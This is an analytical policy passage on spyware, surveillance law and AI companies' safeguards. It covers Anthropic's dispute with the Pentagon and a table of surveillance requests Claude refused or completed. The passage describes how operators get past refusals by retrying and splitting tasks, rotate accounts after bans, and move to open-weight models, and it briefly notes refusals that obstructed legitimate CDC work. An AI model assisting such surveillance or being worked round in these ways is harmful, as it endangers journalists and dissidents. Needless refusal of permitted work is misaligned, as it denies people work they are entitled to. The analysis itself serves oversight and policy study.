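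The order therefore does badly on Ferguson's test. A president can cancel it with a signature, but this administration didn't need to, because the agency that wanted the spyware also certified that its use was allowed. The Constitution still generally requires a warrant to search a phone, but Maria Villegas Bravo of the privacy group EPIC told NPR that outsiders can't tell whether ICE's agents are getting one.

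Sanctions are just as easy to reverse. In December 2025 the US Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list, and two months later a Greek court convicted one of them. NSO remained on a separate trade blacklist in May 2026. The company has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, and its new chairman used to be President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer.

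### Buying data without a warrant

In 2018 the US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies can buy similar records from a data broker without a warrant. In its *Tell Congress* campaign, the government watchdog POGO asks Congress to close this gap.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate didn't pass it. The rule would be fairly easy to enforce because purchases leave invoices, although an agency might still hide a purchase inside a larger contract.

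Supporters hoped to include such limits in the renewal of Section 702, a law that let the National Security Agency collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans. According to Techdirt's *702 reform*, the FBI could search these communications for an American's messages without a warrant, and the person would probably never find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) reported in August that the law had expired more than two months earlier, and urged Congress to add protections before AI outpaces the law. Expiry may not stop collection immediately, because the surveillance court's existing approvals can outlast the statute.

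### British plans and an international code

Britain has no statute written specifically for police face recognition. Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, which the High Court upheld, a senior officer approves each live deployment, so the policy fails the second question on the checklist. It also fails Ferguson's test, because the force can rewrite the policy.

In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law. It asked how serious a crime should be before police can use the technology and when they should need independent approval, and it proposed a new oversight body. The most important question for protesters is whether someone outside the police must approve the watchlist and any later search of protest footage.

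Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to seek agreement on rules for spyware and other commercial hacking tools. More than 20 governments backed its code of practice in April 2025. The code asks them to control how they buy and use such tools and to support victims. It isn't binding, so a victim couldn't sue a government for ignoring it. It may help most if governments that buy a lot of spyware refuse to deal with vendors that sell to abusive customers.

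### Which rules reach a language model

Many of the new rules don't apply to a language model that reads public posts, because the model doesn't hack phones or scan faces and the posts are usually free.

| Rules | Written mainly for | Do they reach a model reading public posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Media Freedom Act | Journalists' sources | Probably, if the aim is to identify a source |
| AI Act | AI systems, by type of use | Partly |
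| EU law on police data | Personal data of any kind | Yes, with weaker protection for public posts |
| EU export rules | Surveillance products | Only if someone designed the product for covert surveillance |
| US order on spyware | Phone hacking | No |
| US bill on buying data | Brokers' records | No |
| Pall Mall code | Hacking tools | No |

The AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. It also treats police profiling during a criminal investigation as high-risk, so the postponed duties will apply to it. But police could ask a model to summarise what each of the 300 protesters at the data centre thinks, as long as they don't ask it to predict crimes. An intelligence service could be exempt from the Act entirely.

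EU law on police data is broader. Police may process information about political opinions only when strictly necessary, and they generally can't let software alone make a decision that seriously harms someone. But one permitted ground for processing such information is that people have made it public themselves, as protesters do when they post it online.

The Media Freedom Act covers more because it forbids surveillance for a particular purpose, whatever tool is used. A court would still have to decide whether analysing Dekker's published articles counts as surveillance. The Act protects journalists and people who work with them, so it would do little for a resident who only signed a petition.

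Another approach is to restrict what officials do with the results. In the US student cases, the courts ruled against deporting people for protected speech, and that reasoning applies whether an analyst, a website or a language model found the posts. Such a restriction comes too late for anyone who has already stopped posting, and it doesn't help if officials hide their reason. A limit on reading posts would have to restrict how many people's posts an agency may analyse without a specific suspicion. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold cost rule could support such a limit in the United States, but courts haven't adopted it.

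### What happened when people went to court

On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the company's Predator spyware. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The journalist Thanasis Koukakis had fought for almost five years to get a ruling. The executives face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended their sentences until an appeal. Nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. The offences included illegal access to computer systems and breaching the secrecy of communications, so Greek law already covered the hacking and the delay had other causes.

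**United States.** WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using its servers to send Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to Access Now. It won in late 2024, and a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. The judge found the award excessive, according to Kovacs (2025), *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. Intellexa once asked a single customer to pay more than twice that $4 million for monitoring ten phones. The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, which matters more than the damages. NSO had told her such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*.

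NSO has appealed against the whole outcome, and the order has already proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it had stopped new NSO phishing attempts and asked the court to hold the company in contempt (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). Meta's only evidence was a statement by one of its investigators, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. The judge refused in October (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). She required "clear and convincing evidence", and WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts.

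Both positions are reasonable. WhatsApp feared that publishing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection, and Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. But a court can't punish a company on evidence it has no fair chance to challenge. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to the judge, NSO's outside lawyers and an independent expert, and forbid them to pass it on.

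People who were hacked have had less success suing NSO than WhatsApp has. Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued the company after at least 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021. A US court dismissed their case on 30 September 2026, and they plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

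Rijtano reports that COPASIR, an Italian parliamentary committee, found the surveillance of Luca Casarini, Giuseppe Caccia and David Yambio lawful. The activists dispute the reasons the authorities gave. If COPASIR is right, Italian law allows intelligence services to hack people who rescue migrants, so the services' compliance with it didn't protect the activists. Francesco Cancellato's case shows a different failure, because the public still doesn't know who hacked him.

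Victims in Spain and Hungary told Rijtano that they couldn't get even basic information, because the authorities cited national security. In Poland, Krzysztof Brejza was running an opposition election campaign when the state's anti-corruption bureau had his phone infected with Pegasus. He says the operators took 85,000 messages and that state television broadcast altered versions. Ferguson's test was designed with this kind of government in mind. Criminal investigations in Poland are still moving slowly.

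**Chile** has gone further than any of these countries in punishing officials. In June 2026 a court sentenced a former judge and a former general to five years in prison for illegally spying on Mauricio Weibel, who was investigating corruption in the army. Weibel had waited six years, according to CPJ. The judge's conviction is a reason not to rely on judicial approval alone.

These cases can't show how much abuse the laws prevent, because the public rarely learns when a judge refuses to approve a hack. In the cases that are known, courts have held vendors accountable more often than they have the officials who ordered the hacking.

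In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended changes that would have addressed many of these failures. It called for EU legislation on spyware, notice to people who had been surveilled, a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones. *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't proposed a spyware law in October 2026 and has repeatedly pointed to existing rules. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of Parliament's inquiry, says "nothing has been done". The Media Freedom Act gives journalists some of what the inquiry wanted, but it gives activists and opposition politicians very little.

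### Banning, licensing or permitting spyware

The case for a **ban** is that spyware collects far more data than an investigation needs and that secrecy makes other limits nearly impossible to check. Under a ban, investigators would only have to prove that an agency had used spyware, not that a particular use was disproportionate. Vendors also depend on keeping software flaws secret, which leaves everyone's phones exposed. Panagiotopoulos notes that Google found Russian state hackers using attacks identical or strikingly similar to those of Intellexa and NSO. EDRi's *Spyware position paper* (2025), from a network of digital rights groups, calls on governments to spend the money on finding and repairing flaws instead.

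Hacking a phone may be the only way to read a kidnapper's encrypted messages in time. A ban on spyware would take that option from police who obey the law, while agencies willing to break the law could continue in secret. Supporters of a ban could reply that police did their work before spyware existed, although criminals then had fewer ways to encrypt their communications.

**Licensing** would let a regulator approve vendors only if they keep a permanent log of every target, accept regular inspections and have a way to cut off abusive customers. Such logs might have revealed who hacked Cancellato. But the government issuing the licence may be a customer itself, or may want good relations with one. Israel already required export licences for Pegasus, and NSO's customers still used it against journalists. Licensing is a more convincing safeguard if an independent body holds the logs and victims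 can ask a court to search them.

The third option is to keep lawful police access, with a warrant for each phone. The Commission's draft reply to Parliament favoured something like this, because spyware can serve important public interests under the right safeguards. Democracies already treat house searches this way. But people notice when police search their house, and they usually don't notice when police hack their phone. The judge hears only the agency's side, and if nobody tells the target later, no one may ever test the agency's claims.

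A warrant system would be much stronger if it required automatic notice to the target. When approving the hack, the court could set a date for notice, perhaps six months after the operation ends, and the agency would have to justify any delay to the court. Dekker would then learn what the ministry had told the judge, and she could challenge it while the records still existed. Notice could still put an informer at risk, so the judge would need power to remove names. A national security exception that let the minister cancel notice without court approval would remove this protection.

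A ban on using face recognition to scan crowds at protests is easier to justify than a ban on all spyware, because police would lose much less. They could still investigate a particular attack by getting a warrant to search for the attacker's face.

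## Judging what AI companies and phone makers can stop

Courts usually rule on surveillance years after it took place. An AI company or a phone maker can sometimes interrupt it, because the operator is using or attacking the company's product. If the ministry in Ruth Dekker's case pastes her articles into a commercial language model, the model can refuse to name her source, and the company can close the ministry's account. If the ministry infects her iPhone, Apple may be able to warn her.

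### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. It gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it does not stop anyone by itself. Every surveillance operator that Anthropic described in September 2026 had agreed to the company's policy and broken it.

| Company | Public rule on surveillance | Government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No surveillance or profiling without consent, including dossiers on journalists, activists and dissidents | Looser terms for US defence, which still prohibit mass surveillance of Americans |
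| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling of people through their private or sensitive information without authorisation | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | No separate rule, but Google may allow exceptions for a substantial public benefit |
| Meta, for Llama | No collecting or inferring of sensitive information without a legal right to it | Espionage forbidden, but Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies in 2024 |

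OpenAI's rule comes from its October 2025 policy, Google's from its December 2024 policy, and Meta's from the terms for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in 2025. Companies revise these policies, so a lawyer should check which version applied when the surveillance took place.

Meta's rule is the easiest for a state to satisfy, because a security service may have a legal right to information that nobody agreed to give it. Meta also can't see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama. The Chinese group "Peer Review" wrote a monitoring tool whose code referred to Llama, and the licence could not stop the tool from running.

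### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. The department's terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection when it asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

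On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain or use a Cold War law to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth also designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

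Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. DW reported that Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported the company with a brief on the dangers of applying AI to data that agencies already collect.

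Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in it. The government objected to a company deciding what the military may do. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, wrote that a supplier can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations".

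Thayer's argument is a serious one in a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. It would be more convincing if the law clearly prohibited mass surveillance. But agencies can buy location data without a warrant, so a department bound only by the law might buy records of the movements of millions of Americans and have a model search them. If the department does not want to do that, Anthropic's restriction would have had little effect on its work, although the two sides could still have disagreed about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

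The restriction also protected fewer people than the public argument suggested. It didn't cover foreigners, and it might not have covered a file on one American reporter. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or enforce the restriction technically, so it had to trust the department to comply.

The courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but confirmed that the department may choose another supplier. The other designation remained in force, and Emil Michael, a senior department official, said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply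 chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic had no way to switch off a deployed model. Refusals built into a model can still obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and the government arranged suitable access.

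On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

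Two rules could matter more for other AI companies than the outcome of this case. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to require "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. If they do, a supplier's public policy on surveillance won't limit the department. In July a defence bill in Congress included a ban on designating a domestic company as a risk because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If passed, the ban would protect a company that refused, but the department could still buy from one that agreed.

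### What Claude refused and what it did

Refusals by the model come next. Anthropic's own account of them is mixed.

| Operation | Claude refused | Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation, and fake personas on a large scale | Profiled vulnerable people and wrote messages to possible informants |
| Chinese police academy student | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | Named ten people for police action, after further prompting |
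| Two Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Wrote much of their surveillance software |
| Iranian spyware builder | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Completed smaller tasks that looked harmless |
| Malian interception platform | No refusals reported | Did most of the engineering |

The refusals blocked particular requests, but none of them ended any of these operations. In Syria, Claude refused to help with interrogation but still helped the operator find and approach potential informants.

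Even a high refusal rate can give limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each openly malicious request independently had a one in ten chance of success, a user who made ten would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A user who kept trying would receive an average of nine refusals before the first success. Repeated refusals are therefore useful evidence for the people who decide whether to close an account, even when a request eventually succeeds.

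Requests for software are harder to judge than open requests to profile someone, such as a request to profile Dekker and find her source, because a request for code may not include the target or the purpose. A marketing firm, a university or a secret police force could use a program that collects posts and matches accounts, and the customer can add the names later on another computer. Most of the small tasks in a large project are also ordinary programming, and if Claude refused them all, it would be useless to many honest programmers.

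This explains only part of the failure, because some of the software requests revealed their purpose. The Malian consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes dossiers, and that component kept its data indefinitely. The Iranian units had Claude build a tool for unmasking messenger users and a fake page for collecting national identity numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese police and state security cases. In one of those cases, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

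### Bans and the move to open-weight models

Anthropic banned every account it identified in these operations. The ban seems to have worked best against S2T, the private intelligence vendor, because Anthropic caught its project in the pilot stage. In Mali, closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the software but came too late to stop the surveillance, because the finished platform ran on local models.

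Closing an account doesn't necessarily stop its owner from using the service. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Operators can also switch to an open-weight model, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Sabin that some have done so.

Critics can fairly argue that AI companies' bans are pointless against operators who use models to read posts. Sorting posts by political leaning doesn't require the strongest model, and DeepSeek costs far less than Claude Fable 5.2 for this work, so a ban might even save an operator money.

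Bans are more useful against people who are still building something. If Anthropic had caught the Malian consultant halfway through, he would have had to finish with another model or hire programmers. The delay would have lasted at most until open-weight models matched the one he lost. Even a few months can be enough for a protest to take place or a source to leave the country. Anthropic doesn't report how long any banned operator took to recover, so nobody can say how much delay bans have caused.

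Exposure can have a lasting effect even when a ban doesn't. Malian journalists now have good reason to think that changing SIM cards won't hide them, and lawyers know which mobile operators to question. They know this because the consultant used a commercial model, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report if he had started with an open-weight one.

Strict enforcement therefore limits what a company can learn, because it cannot see what operators do after they leave. A company could leave a suspicious account open to learn more, but it would then be knowingly helping the operator. That might be defensible for a few days if the operator was running a pilot with invented data, but it would be very hard to defend if someone was using the model to recruit informants.

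### Sharing evidence and warning targets

Sharing evidence can stop an operator from moving to another company. For example, Anthropic removed an account because of OpenAI's tip about Kenya, which concerned a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier violations. That case involved propaganda, but a tip about a surveillance operator could work the same way.

Anthropic also shares evidence with authorities when it considers this appropriate. That may help when a foreign government is responsible, but if Anthropic reported the ministry's account to Dekker's own government, the ministry might learn it had been caught, and Dekker might be no better off.

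The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's report doesn't mention warning the people being profiled. An AI company may have good reason not to contact them, because they usually aren't its customers and a message could put someone in China at greater risk. But the journalists at the Uyghur Post work abroad and are easy to find. Anthropic could have warned them through a press freedom group, which would have helped them prepare for mass complaints against their accounts.

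Phone makers and platforms can contact targets more easily, because the targets are their own users. In the Italian cases, warnings from Apple and WhatsApp came too late to prevent some infections, but they prompted the examinations in which Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite.

In May 2025, an attacker posing as a US State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, an expert on Russian military operations, to create and send special passwords that bypass the second login check. Citizen Lab reports that Google spotted and blocked the attack, which Google attributed to a Russian state-backed operator. Google controls the email accounts the attacker was trying to enter, but spyware on a phone may never connect to Google's servers.

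Companies have a reason to delay warnings, because an attacker who learns of one immediately may work out how the company detected the attack. Google said in 2021 that it sends warnings about government-backed attacks in batches for this reason. Even a delayed warning could include the approximate dates of the attack and the app involved, so that Dekker's laboratory would know which logs to preserve first.

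### UltraMob in the App Store

Apple checks apps before people can download them, but in 2026 a spyware app passed its checks and stayed on the App Store for about six months. The Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno named the spyware UltraMob and attributed it to Robco, a previously unknown Italian vendor. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that another company, MKV, published the app as MySupport on 31 March. Apple removed it on 7 October, after the researchers reported it (*UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026)).

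MySupport claimed to diagnose problems with a phone's network and calls. It got access to the microphone through an "audio test" and to contacts and photos through features for removing duplicates. Paganini (2026) explains in *UltraMob* that it could also track the phone's location and, on some iPhones, read WhatsApp.

The spying functions stayed off until the user entered a code and ran a shortcut, an automated routine on the iPhone. The researchers think the operators gave the code only to people they wanted to watch. An Apple reviewer without the code would have seen an app that worked roughly as described. That makes Apple's failure to catch the app easier to understand, but Apple could still have asked why a network tool needed access to a user's photographs.

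Fewer than 5,000 people downloaded the app, and the researchers found no victims. Since most people who downloaded it may never have received a code, the download figure is weak evidence of how many people the operators watched. Nobody has identified the customer. Italian prosecutors authorised about 5,200 interceptions using this kind of software in 2024, according to EDRi's *Inside Italy’s low-cost spyware economy*, so some of the app's uses could have been lawful. Apple can't tell from the app whether a judge has approved its use, and leaving it in the store would have exposed people whose surveillance no judge had considered.

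Fake websites of Italian phone companies offered Android users the spyware directly, and at least one included instructions for switching off Google's malware scanner. EDRi reports that Italian vendors or their customers have also used shell companies to get malicious apps into Google's store. When a source is told to install an app, an editor can treat its presence in an official store as some evidence that it is safe, but not as proof.

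### Customer checks and outside audits

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and AI companies could do the same. Checking identities would make it harder for one person to open 29 accounts, or for Iranian propagandists to register despite Anthropic's block on access from Iran. But these checks wouldn't have been enough in Mali, where the subscriber was probably a real consultant. Anthropic would also have had to ask what he was building and for whom. Checks on new customers also miss people who use someone else's account. In one criminal case, attackers used a stolen key to an organisation's AI account for about three weeks.

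Requiring everyone to prove their identity would harm some of the people these checks are meant to protect. Dekker might use a language model to sort leaked documents, and a dissident might use one to translate a complaint. A record linking their legal names to those conversations would interest the governments that want to watch them. A better rule would apply only to customers who process data about large numbers of named people. Those customers would have to explain where the data came from and who receives the results.

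App stores could adopt a similar rule. Apple could require developers to give reviewers every code that unlocks a hidden function, and remove any app whose developer withheld one. It could also check who controls a publisher. MKV and Robco had the same administrator, although this would have meant little to Apple before anyone knew that Robco made spyware.

Outside audits would make the public less dependent on each company's account of its own failures. An auditor could regularly give every major model the same invented surveillance tasks, including software projects spread over several sessions, and publish the share each model completed. The tasks would have to stay secret, or companies could train their models to refuse those particular requests and little else.

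To measure how quickly a company finds real operators, an auditor would need the date of each banned account's first violation, the date of the ban, and whether the company found the account itself or received a tip. Testing the model wouldn't provide this information. The auditor could check a sample of these account records without reading the conversations of customers who had done nothing suspicious. A government that buys the company's models shouldn't choose the auditor, since some of the accounts might be its own.
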